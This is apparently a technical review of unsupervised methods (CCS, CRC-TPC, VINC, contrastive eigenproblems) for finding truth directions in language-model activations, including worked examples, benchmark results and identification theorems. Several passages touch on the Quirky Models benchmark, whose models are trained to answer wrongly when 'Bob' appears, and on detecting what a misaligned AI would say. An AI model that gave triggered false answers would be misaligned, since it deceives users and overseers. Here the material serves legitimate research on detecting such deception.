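To use VINC, a researcher writes several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. The invariance term penalises a direction if activations along it differ among paraphrases of the same sentence. The other two terms use the average activations of each group of paraphrases. A later version, VINC-S, adds a term for any available labels.

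For a direction w of length 1, each term has the form wᵀAw, where A is a square table of numbers (a matrix) computed from the activations. The researcher multiplies each matrix by a chosen weight and adds them up, which gives a single matrix A. The best direction must then satisfy

Aw = μw

for some number μ. In other words, multiplying w by A only rescales it. Such a w is an eigenvector of A and μ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that the score wᵀAw equals μ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue. Standard software finds it directly, without random starting points or any risk of stopping at a poor solution. Reversing w leaves the score unchanged, so the sign is still undetermined.

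EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, whose language models are trained to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" appears. The team fitted probes to easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. The differences between methods were small. Averaged over all layers, with one style of paraphrase, VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648 with its best settings. CRC-TPC reached 0.611, and a simple supervised method based on the difference between the average activations for true and false examples reached 0.63.

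The variance term was important, which surprised the team because they had considered it unprincipled. Paraphrase invariance might have helped slightly, but negation consistency made the results worse when averaged over all layers. The team described the project's empirical side as largely unsuccessful. They also noted that the test was weakened by probing activations at the answer token, a position that the models' special training hadn't covered.

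### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem also used eigenvectors, but in order to find relative consistency. For a direction w, define three sums over all pairs:

- c = Σ(X + Y)², which is large if the members have a lot in common along w.
- d = Σ(X − Y)², which is large if they differ a lot.
- t = Σ(X² + Y²), the total variation along w.

CRC-TPC finds the direction with the largest d. The difference form of the new method finds the direction with the largest d − t, so a direction scores well only if the members differ along it by more than expected from the activations' general variation. *Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning* (2020) describes contrastive PCA, a general technique of this kind that finds directions with high variance in one dataset and low variance in another.

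One could also look for the smallest c − t, since the members should cancel out when added together. Expanding the squares gives c + d = 2t, and so

d − t = t − c = −2ΣXY.

The two searches therefore give the same direction. Comparison with the variance expansion shows that the method drops the confidence part of CRC-TPC and keeps the consistency part. This works better than keeping only the consistency term of CCS because −2ΣXY grows with the size of the values. A direction along which all values are close to 0 satisfies the CCS term almost perfectly but scores almost 0 on −2ΣXY.

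The ratio form maximizes d/t instead. This ratio is 2 if the members of every pair are exact opposites and 0 if they are equal. Since c/t + d/t = 2, minimizing c/t is again equivalent.

In matrix form, let D be the table whose rows are the differences x⁺ − x⁻, and let Z be the table containing all the individual activations. The two problems are

(DᵀD − ZᵀZ)w = μw and DᵀDw = ωZᵀZw,

where μ equals d − t and ω equals d/t.

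Here is an example with four pairs and two activations. The first activation is 1 in one member of each pair and −1 in the other, as an ideal truth feature would be. The second depends mostly on something the members share, such as the topic of the question, with a small difference between them:

| Pair | x⁺ | x⁻ | x⁺ − x⁻ | x⁺ + x⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 31.5) | (−1, 28.5) | (2, 3) | (0, 60) |
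| 2 | (1, −31.5) | (−1, −28.5) | (2, −3) | (0, −60) |
| 3 | (−1, 31.5) | (1, 28.5) | (−2, 3) | (0, 60) |
| 4 | (−1, −31.5) | (1, −28.5) | (−2, −3) | (0, −60) |

Both activations already have a mean of 0 in each column, so mean subtraction changes nothing. They are also uncorrelated, so the eigenvectors are simply the two activations:

| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| d, which CRC-TPC maximises | 16 | 36 |
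| t | 8 | 7,218 |
| d − t | 8 | −7,182 |
| d/t | 2 | 0.005 |

CRC-TPC selects the second activation because 36 is larger than 16. The second activation's differences are positive for pairs 1 and 3, whereas the first activation's are positive for pairs 1 and 2, so CRC-TPC gets only half of the answers right. Both new forms select the first activation, as does the midpoint-displacement loss for any λ above about 0.0014.

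Halving the scale of the second activation would reduce its d from 36 to 9, and CRC-TPC would then select correctly. This sensitivity to scale led Burns and colleagues to the bimodal search. The ratio d/t doesn't depend on scale, but the difference d − t does, so if two features both flipped perfectly within pairs, the difference form would select the one with the larger scale.

If there are fewer pairs than activations, many directions will usually reach the ratio form's maximum of 2 exactly, just as many candidates satisfy negation consistency exactly. The ratio form therefore needs many pairs or some way of limiting the directions.

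Two other methods lead to the same solution as the difference form. Setting λ to 0.5 in the midpoint-displacement loss gives 2E(XY), which is smallest where −2ΣXY is largest. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) introduced the other method, contrast-consistent reflection, in *Truth-value judgment in language models* as a variant of CCS that converges more reliably. It fits a flat boundary so that reflecting x⁻ across it gives a point as close as possible to x⁺. For w of length 1, the squared distance between x⁺ and the reflection is |x⁺ − x⁻|² + 4XY. Only 4XY depends on w, so minimising the squared distances also minimises ΣXY. The original method uses unsquared distances, which give less weight to extreme pairs, so its results can differ slightly.

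Schouten and Bloem had hoped to get two directions from the two versions of each problem. If truth is correlated with another feature, the best direction for distinguishing true activations from false ones may differ from the best direction for changing one into the other. Their method can't separate these two directions because c + d always equals 2t.

### Agreement with CCS

The researchers compared the methods on nine datasets, reading the activations of Llama 2 7B either at the answer or at the full stop after it. EntailmentBank contains science questions with supporting facts, and SNLI asks whether a statement follows from the description of a picture. Here are six of the results:

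| Dataset and token | CCS, lowest to highest | CCS median | CRC-TPC | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99–99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Cities, full stop | 98–99% | 98% | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Comparisons, full stop | 92–92% | 92% | 56% | 93% | 94% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92–93% | 93% | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48–94% | 93% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
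| SNLI, answer | 49–90% | 86% | 77% | 82% | 73% |

Both closed-form alternatives match CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS reaches the same accuracy from every starting point. When its accuracy varies, they score between its best and worst results, sometimes below its median. Their advantage on those datasets is giving a single result instead of a range.

CRC-TPC's failures at the full stop resemble the four-pair example. For cities, the top component of the differences is 51% accurate and the second is 97%. The second component reaches 92% for Amazon reviews, and the fourth reaches 94% for comparisons. The differences therefore contained truth each time, but something else varied more.

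These results are hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's. The difference form keeps only negative covariance, the term EleutherAI found harmful, and drops variance, the term it found most useful. But EleutherAI averaged over every layer and tested whether probes still worked on harder questions and in contexts where the model gave wrong answers, while Schouten and Bloem used one layer of one model and ordinary test questions. Their results support the difference form as a stable replacement for CCS, but don't show that it is better at finding truth when a model's answers are false.

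### What the eigenvalues reveal about the data

An eigenproblem gives a full set of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the members of each pair contrast along it. If the pairs isolate a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews at the answer token. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread for SNLI, and in general they were most evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was least reliable. Researchers can check for this pattern without labels, but a single large eigenvalue doesn't show that the feature is truth. Two features that always change together would also produce only one large eigenvalue.

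The most informative case was COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. One example is whether guests whose host served them dinner were more likely to be gracious or to go hungry as a result. CCS usually did little better than chance, but its best run at the answer token reached 68%, so the activations contained some relevant information.

Two eigenvalues stood out. To interpret the first direction, Schouten and Bloem read the questions on which it gave the most extreme values. It gave high values to unpleasant answers and low values to pleasant ones, whether or not they were plausible:

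| Situation | Unpleasant answer | Value | Pleasanter answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A host served dinner | His guests went hungry | 3.23 | His guests were gracious | −2.25 |
| A woman filed a restraining order against a man | The man stalked her | 3.32 | The man called her | −2.48 |
| A scientist conducted an experiment | She fabricated her data | 3.91 | She validated her theory | −2.94 |

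An unpleasant answer can be the less likely one, such as going hungry as a result of being served dinner, or the more likely one, such as stalking as the reason for a restraining order. The values were close to 0 when neither answer was much more pleasant than the other. The pairs isolated sentiment more strongly than truth.

The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The second principal component of the differences reached 71%, so principal component analysis would have been enough here if researchers looked past the first component, as Emmons had recommended. Researchers can see that the first direction is about sentiment by reading examples, but they still needed labels to confirm that the second tracks truth.

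### Finding several directions on purpose

Schouten and Bloem also used the difference form to look for more than one feature. For each city in the cities data, they wrote four sentences, affirming and denying that it lies in the correct country and in an incorrect one. They put the differences from all six pairs of these sentences into D. Swapping the correct and incorrect countries only rearranges the pairs, so forming them doesn't require knowing which country is correct.

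The first direction separated true sentences from false ones. The second separated them by whether they would be true with any "not" removed, and the third by whether they contained "not". For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, would be true without the "not", and is negated. The first two directions correspond to the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions that Bürger and colleagues had estimated from labelled statements.

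Any four points can differ from their average along at most three directions, so finding three for a single city would mean little. The same three directions also worked for held-out cities, which is the informative result.

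## Choosing the layer, the token and the form of the readout

The closed-form methods don't need a random starting point, but a researcher still has to choose which activations to give them. In a model with 32 layers, there are 64 places to search in the last two tokens alone, and at each place the readout can be linear or more complicated. These choices can affect accuracy as much as the choice of method does.

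### Choosing a layer by its loss

The obvious way to choose a layer and token without labels is to run the search at each combination and keep the one with the lowest property loss, just as CCS keeps the lowest-loss result from ten starting points. Burns and colleagues did this on a small scale. They read the last layer by default, but T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have two, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. They tried both and used whichever generally had the lower loss, which was the decoder for T0 and the encoder for the other two.

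Losses from different layers are hard to compare, though. In the toy fit, a weight of 1 on the truth activation gave a loss of 0.072 and a weight of 3 gave 0.0022. If a later layer stored the same feature at three times the scale, a weight of 1 would give 0.0022 there, although the feature would be no clearer. Burns and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the activations by their average size.

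The layer with the lowest loss may have a poor probe. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probe at that layer had learned to detect negation.

Overfitting adds to the problem, because researchers usually compute the loss on the same pairs they used to fit the probe. One researcher reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J and also computed the loss on new pairs. The loss on the new pairs was sometimes above 0.20, which is the loss of a probe that gives every answer 0.4. The probes often rated both answers to a new question as true, or both as false, but they were still accurate because they usually gave the correct answer the higher value.

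Burns replied that performance on new pairs matters less for a method without labels, because a researcher can always add the hard questions to the fitting data. That is reasonable if the goal is to answer those questions. But if most layers can reach a low loss by overfitting, the loss on the fitted pairs is a poor guide to which layer to use, so comparing layers on held-out pairs is safer.

### Choosing a layer by its accuracy

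Many researchers instead try every layer and report the most accurate one. Measuring accuracy requires labels, so the result is no longer fully unsupervised, even if the loss used none. Choosing a layer can also take far more labels than choosing the sign of a probe, for which 11 were enough in the earlier example. To tell a layer with 85% accuracy from one with 80%, about 460 labelled questions are needed for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, assuming independent errors.

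Choosing the best layer on the test questions also inflates the score. A useless probe averages about 52% on 400 balanced questions if the researcher picks the better sign. The best of 32 such probes would average about 56% if they were independent. The inflation is smaller when neighbouring layers have similar activations, but trying several tokens and templates increases it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares errors in interpretability to a well-known mistake in brain imaging. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues note that probing can likewise produce plausible results on networks with random weights. Researchers can guard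 against this by choosing the layer on one set of labelled questions, reporting accuracy on another, and repeating the whole procedure on a randomised network.

### Middle layers and last layers

Burns and colleagues also ran CCS on every second layer of their six models. For T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better on activations from the middle of the network than on those near the output. If CCS only recovered the model's answers, it should have worked best on the layers closest to the output.

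The difference was clearest with the misleading prefix. CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA's decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, while its accuracy on the encoder held up. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the input was divided differently in the two tests. In the decoder tests, the encoder got the question and the decoder got the proposed answer. In the encoder tests, the encoder got both, since its activations would otherwise have been identical for the two members of a pair.

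In models that generate text from left to right, the last layer mainly predicts the next token. The researcher who reran CCS tested whether this matters by adding text after the answer. A full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate in GPT-J's last layer. Reading the activations eight layers earlier gave better results. The added text had no effect on CCS in UnifiedQA's encoder at either depth.

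A supervised probe still worked in GPT-J's last layer with the added text, so the layer still contained information about truth, but perhaps it was no longer prominent enough for CCS to find.

Middle layers also did well on the Quirky Models benchmark, where both supervised and unsupervised probes generalised from easy questions to hard ones. But a layer can be too early as well as too late. Poulis and colleagues got reversed rankings in early layers.

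### The answer or the full stop

The effect of the token depends on the dataset. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem report these mean accuracies for CCS, with the standard deviation across starting points in brackets:

| Dataset | Answer | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71% (14) | 85% (6) |
| EntailmentBank | 79% (10) | 82% (16) |
| Comparisons | 100% (0) | 91% (0) |
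| COPA | 59% (6) | 48% (2) |

The full stop was better for SNLI, and the answer token was better for comparisons and COPA. The median SNLI accuracy at the answer token was 86%, so a typical probe there was about as good as one at the full stop. The mean was lower at the answer token because more of the starting points led to failures.

At the answer token, the members of a pair contain different words, which directly affect the activations. At the full stop, both members have the same token, so their activations can differ only if the network has carried information forward from the answer. Reading at the full stop therefore reduces the direct effect of the answer word, but the network may carry forward something other than truth.

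### Linear and nonlinear readouts

CCS can also use a nonlinear probe, which helps if no single direction captures how the network represents the concept. But for 4,096-dimensional activations, a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units has about 100 times as many parameters as a linear probe, so it can satisfy negation consistency on a typical set of pairs in many more ways that have nothing to do with truth.

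A property loss constrains a probe much less than labels do in supervised probing, so a linear probe is the safer default. If only a nonlinear probe reaches a low loss, the probe's extra flexibility may explain the result better than a hidden concept does.

### Twenty probes at right angles

Even at a fixed layer and token, many linear probes can do well. The researcher who reran CCS tested probes with random, unfitted weights. These probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, which makes 50% a misleading baseline. Burns agreed that researchers should compare CCS with random probes, but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

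The next test used a method called recursive CCS, which Nora Belrose suggested:

1. Fit a CCS probe in the usual way.
2. Fit another, requiring its direction to be at right angles to the first.
3. Continue, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

With probes fitted to all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA, where it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the next, after the first direction was removed. These tests covered only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so they don't show that every task has so many good directions.

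Separate runs of ordinary CCS nevertheless tended to find similar directions. The search is therefore biased toward some of the good directions, but not necessarily toward the one the network uses.

Burns had hoped that a network would contain only a few features resembling truth, so that a little extra information could pick out the right one. Twenty directions seem to make this harder, because combinations of them often work too. Including or excluding each one gives about a million combinations, which would take 20 bits to distinguish.

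Burns thought the 20 probes might be different boundaries between the same two groups. Two well-separated groups have many possible boundaries in a space with thousands of dimensions. On this view, the important question is whether the probes classify the same examples differently, which their similar accuracies don't show.

For example, suppose true statements have average activations of (1, 1) and false ones have (−1, −1), with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in each activation. A probe that uses only the first activation is right 84% of the time, and so is one that uses only the second. The two probes' directions are at right angles, but both depend on the same difference between the groups. A probe that adds the two activations is right 92% of the time.

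Removing the direction (1, 1) from the data leaves only the difference between the two activations. This difference averages 0 for both true and false statements, so no linear probe can do better than chance. Likewise, in the experiment, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy when the researcher removed the direction between the average activations of true and false statements.

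This does not show that there was only one truth feature, because the toy data would look the same if the first activation tracked truth and the second tracked popular opinion, as long as popular opinion was right about every statement in the dataset. Removing the direction (1, 1) would still make both probes fail. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to compare the probes' answers on questions where truth and popular opinion differ.

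"The truth direction" can therefore refer to several things. The direction that best classifies statements may differ from the one whose removal makes them impossible to classify, and CCS may find neither. If removing a CCS direction doesn't change a network's behaviour, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use information about truth, because most of that information can survive the removal.

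### Directions that change between layers

A direction found at one layer may also be wrong for another. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracks directions for 17 concepts, including certainty, sentiment and negation, across the layers of 29 language models. For nearly every concept, Henry used 250 pairs of passages, each with one passage that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. The direction at each layer is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. This method uses labeled passages, so it is supervised and uses no property loss.

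Henry divided each model's layers into segments around the points where the two groups were furthest apart relative to their spread, then compared the directions at the start and end of each segment. Their average cosine similarity was 0.285, and it was below 0.1 for 15% of the combinations of concept and model. Directions estimated from two halves of the same set of pairs at a single layer had a similarity of about 0.97, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the change. But that check used layers where the groups were well separated, and estimates at the start of a segment may be noisier. The average also depends on where the segments begin and end.

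The first version, from May 2026, proposed reading a concept just after its direction settles. The revised version, from August, tests this by removing directions from the activations and measuring how far apart the two groups remain at the last layer. Removing them just after each segment worked better in 69% of cases than removing them at the point of greatest separation. But when Henry compared the chosen layers with others at a similar depth, the chosen layers did better only 53% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

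The advantage therefore came from using later layers, which the test favours because the network has fewer layers left in which to rebuild what the researcher removed. This result is a strong reason to fit a separate probe at each layer instead of reusing one direction throughout the network. It doesn't show which layer is best for reading a concept, and it doesn't contradict the good results from middle layers.

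### Searching a list of features

Hänni's recipe ideally searches a finite list of the network's own features, which would remove much of this freedom. Suppose the list has a million features, and each irrelevant one has opposite signs on the two members of a pair half of the time. About one irrelevant feature would then pass a test of 20 pairs by chance. With 40 pairs, the chance that any would pass is about one in a million. By contrast, a search over every direction in a 4,096-dimensional space can satisfy negation consistency exactly on 4,000 arbitrary pairs.

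A list protects against coincidences, but not against features that really differ within the pairs, such as sentiment in COPA. The list also has to contain the intended concept.

One possible list is the set of neurons. Each neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed vector by how active the neuron is and adds the result to the running list of activations. Anthropic (2023) considered neurons a poor unit for human understanding because many respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This mixing of unrelated inputs was a major reason for training sparse autoencoders to produce dictionaries of features instead.

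Several researchers reconsidered neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

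Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is compatible with Henry's directions changing between layers, since different neurons could contribute to the same concept at different depths.

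A concept may still involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse and predictable, but their sparsity figures come from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

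Researchers have used individual neurons in practice, though without property tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and the words they promoted in the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. *ActivationReasoning* uses logic with a feature dictionary, but only after identifying the concepts.

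A property test for neurons would need a different loss from the one CCS uses. A neuron that responds only to false claims about animals would be inactive on most pairs. On those pairs, a readout of that neuron with b = 0 would give 0.5 to both members, for a loss of 0.25, even if the readout were right whenever the neuron was active. The search could instead score each neuron only on pairs that activate it, or add the activations of several neurons.

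Adding neurons together enlarges the search, but the number of pairs needed stays fairly small. A million neurons form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three, and about 57 pairs would reduce the expected number of sets that pass by chance to one. Checking every set would take a great deal of computation, but the search would still need far fewer pairs than a search over every direction.

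## Why a low loss does not identify the concept

Every CCS probe has the same loss as its reverse, and a few labelled questions are enough to choose between them. But Farquhar and colleagues proved in December 2023 that for any set of answers to yes-or-no questions, even random ones, some probe values give those answers and have the lowest possible CCS loss. Many different features therefore satisfy the stated property equally well, which is known as the identification problem.

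### Zero loss for any set of answers

For the first theorem, let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. A probe that assigns p⁺ = h to the "Yes" member of each pair and p⁻ = 1 − h to the "No" member has a CCS loss of 0, and its answers match h on every question.

To prove this, substitute p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h into the loss. The consistency term is (h + (1 − h) − 1)², which is 0. Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The probe's answer comes from the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h because both equal h.

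Suppose we toss a coin for each of three questions, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

| Question | Correct answer | Coin toss, h | p⁺ | p⁻ | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Are dolphins birds? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the Nile longer than the Thames? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A probe can label "cats are mammals" as false and still have the lowest possible loss. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and a probe can reach that same loss with any of them. One set is entirely right, one is entirely wrong, and the other six are mixed. Choosing between a probe and its reverse takes one bit of information, but choosing among all possible sets of answers to n questions takes n bits, as much as labelling every question by hand.

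A real CCS probe can't reach a loss of exactly 0, but it can get as close as we like.

### Uncertain probes

The second theorem shows that truth has no advantage among probes with less extreme outputs either. It uses the symmetric version of the loss, which corrects the downward bias.

For any probe p and any set of answers g, there is a probe that gives the answers in g and has exactly the same loss as p on every pair. Where p already gives the answer in g, the new probe keeps p's two values. Where p gives the other answer, the new probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻.

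Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ does not change the loss. The new values add up to 2 − p⁺ − p⁻, which is as far from 1 as the original sum. The symmetric confidence term is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the replacement only rearranges these four numbers. But the average that determines the answer changes from m to 1 − m, which moves it to the other side of 0.5 and reverses the answer.

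Suppose a probe answers all three questions correctly, and we want the answers from the coin tosses instead:

| Question | Original p⁺, p⁻ | Answer | New p⁺, p⁻ | Answer | Symmetric loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.1, 0.8 | No | 0.02 |
| Are dolphins birds? | 0.3, 0.8 | No | 0.3, 0.8 | No | 0.05 |
| Is the Nile longer than the Thames? | 0.6, 0.3 | Yes | 0.6, 0.3 | Yes | 0.10 |

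The published proof omits the case where the average, m, is exactly 0.5. Then 1 − m is also 0.5, so the answer doesn't change. Such ties are rare enough that this hardly matters.

### Can a linear probe do this?

Both theorems are about values, and as Farquhar and colleagues say, they don't guarantee that any function of the activations produces those values. A CCS probe also has to be a linear function followed by a sigmoid, and gradient descent has to find it.

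Unless the activations happen to be linearly related, a linear probe can satisfy negation consistency on the pairs used for fitting while giving any set of answers except all "Yes" or all "No", which mean subtraction excludes. With 4,096 activations, the probe has far more weights than it needs for consistency on 600 pairs, and the remaining weights are enough to determine the answers too.

Such a probe has only memorised the coin tosses. It would have no pattern to follow on new pairs, so a high loss on them would reveal the memorisation. A feature that the network itself computes, such as whether a question is about an animal, is a more serious distractor. The probe in the first theorem would have to give 1 to "Yes" after questions about animals and to "No" after all other questions, which requires detecting whether the answer matches the question's topic.

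A linear readout can't detect whether the answer word matches the category if the network has only one direction for animals and another for the answer word. Adding the weighted sums for "animal, Yes" and "other, No" gives the same total as adding those for "animal, No" and "other, Yes", because each total includes "animal", "other", "Yes" and "No" once. So the first two sums can't both be positive while the last two are both negative. The network would need another direction for the match, or equivalently for its opposite, the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true.

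Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, claimed that language models often do have such directions. Marks (2024) thought this was absurd and set out to refute it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, but conceded after running the test that Shah was right. The test used statements about cities and their negations, with "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe on layer 14 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared, although a model has no obvious reason to keep track of this. A linear probe could still detect it after Marks subtracted separate means for the negated and the plain statements, which made "not" itself undetectable to a linear probe.

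These probes used labels, so they show that the directions exist, but they don't show that an unsupervised search would find them. The effect may also vary between models. A commenter who tried something similar with Amazon reviews and a different model got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the combination. Shah and Marks both expected most such directions to be much less prominent than ordinary features.

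More mean subtraction is not an obvious fix, because a correction that removed every feature with the distractor's form would also remove truth. Shah pointed out in the comments on *Discussion*, a post that accompanied the theorems, that the feature CCS is meant to find has this same form. "Yes" is correct when it matches the answer to the question, just as the distractor's value is 1 when "Yes" matches "animal".

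Which feature CCS finds therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads the search to one of many solutions that fit equally well. The prompt, the model and the optimiser all contribute to this bias. Farquhar and colleagues argue that none of them gives a reason to expect the probe to find truth. In their experiments, putting a random word or a character's opinion in the prompt was often enough to make the probe pick up that feature instead. CCS may still find truth, but the theorems show that a low loss is not by itself a sign that it has.

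### Distorted probabilities

Other properties leave ambiguities too. Suppose a readout t gives the network's exact probability for every sentence. Now pass its values through a function φ for which

φ(1 − t) = 1 − φ(t).

The graph of such a function looks the same after half a turn around the point (½, ½), which is why Hänni calls it antisymmetric around that point. Negation consistency survives any such distortion, since φ(t) + φ(1 − t) = 1. Here are two examples:

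| Readout | "Cats are mammals" | Its negation | "It will rain tomorrow" | Its negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities, t | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sharpened, t² / (t² + (1 − t)²) | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| Values above 0.8 or below 0.2 reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The sharpened readout gives the same answers as the exact one but has a lower CCS loss because of the confidence term. The last readout has the same loss as the exact one, although it is wrong precisely where the network is most certain.

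The rule about "and" does help here. If the probabilities of "It will rain", "It will rain and be warm" and "It will rain and not be warm" are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the sharpened values are 0.692, 0.308 and 0.059. The last two no longer add up to the first, leaving a residual of 0.325. With enough conjunctions, the only φ that satisfies the rule is the one that leaves every value unchanged.

### Expected dollars and expected apples

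For utilities, more tests of the same rule don't help. A lottery is a gamble over several outcomes, and its utility should be the probability-weighted average of their utilities:

u(lottery) = Σ pᵢ u(outcomeᵢ).

Suppose outcome A is $100, outcome B is 10 apples, and the lottery gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7:

| Readout | A | B | Lottery | Weighted average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
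| Expected dollars | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected apples | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Expected dollars minus 20 times expected apples | 100 | −200 | −110 | −110 |

All three readouts satisfy the rule exactly. Yet someone who cares about dollars prefers A to the lottery and the lottery to B, while someone who cares about apples has the opposite preferences. Adding more lotteries would not eliminate either readout, because the rule holds for the expected amount of anything.

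Hänni noticed this and pointed out that it also affects a search for preferences, because ranking lotteries by the expectation of any quantity satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model so that its utilities become prominent. That might work, but the researcher would then be identifying the concept by its prominence, and would need other evidence that the change had made the right quantity prominent.

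### True, or commonly believed?

Levinstein and Herrmann had made a similar argument about truth in June 2023. Take any sentence x and any property P that sentences can have, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1,

because the second statement is just the negation of the first. A probe could therefore satisfy negation consistency by tracking "x is true and commonly believed".

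A probe that tested every sentence for being both true and commonly believed would give 0 to an obscure truth, which few people believe, and 0 to its negation, which is false. The two values would add up to 0, not 1. To get a low loss, the probe would have to test the negation differently, by checking whether either the negation is true or the original is not commonly believed. It is hard to see why a network would compute that.

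A simpler distractor is the probability that a typical person would give the sentence. If that person's opinions are consistent, the probabilities for a sentence and its negation always add up to 1, even for obscure sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann add that checking all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties but would still leave many besides truth.

### Simulated believers

Language models are trained to predict text by writers who disagree about many things, so tracking what each writer believes improves their predictions. For example, a model given the first half of a web page arguing that the Earth is flat will predict the second half better if it infers what the writer believes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes research dating back to 2022 on the idea that models infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author. *When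 Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models linearly represent other people's beliefs as well as their own.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this the main reason to expect trouble for future methods, including ones that use many more logical rules than CCS. Suppose the flat-Earth writer gives a probability of 0.9 to "The Earth is flat", 0.1 to the Earth being flat and astronauts having walked on the Moon, and 0.8 to the Earth being flat and astronauts not having walked there. An astronomer's three values might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Both sets satisfy the rule about "and", and both can satisfy every other law of probability. Those laws only require a person's opinions to be consistent with each other, so someone can satisfy them all and still be wrong about nearly everything.

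Adding rules about "and", "or" and "if" can rule out coin tosses and sharpened probabilities, but it can't distinguish one consistent believer from another. Strict rules could exclude the beliefs of real people, who are not perfectly consistent, but the model's own beliefs may not be consistent either. In *Discussion*, the researchers point out that even approximately consistent probabilities take a great deal of computation, and they doubt that a powerful AI system would have them. The rules could then exclude the model's own beliefs and keep those of an idealised character.

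One commenter on that post went further and questioned whether the model has any beliefs to find. On this view, a model trained only to predict human text simulates people and has no beliefs of its own. The closest thing would be something like an average of human opinion, which the commenter would look for around the middle layers, before the model adjusts for the particular writer.

### Huben's early reservations

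Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, raised the worry about simulated people in the same month as the original CCS paper. Burns had imagined that an advanced model might have about three features resembling truth: what a human would say, what the model believes and what a misaligned AI system would say. Huben thought that a model good at role-play could have hundreds, such as what a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist or a superhuman liberal would say. These features would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. CCS's 29% error rate would make it even harder to tell them apart.

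Huben also objected that the experiments measured agreement with the correct answers, which is the same as measuring a model's knowledge only if the model knows all the answers. A method could do well on film reviews and still fail on a question about the model's own plans, where nobody has a correct answer to check against.

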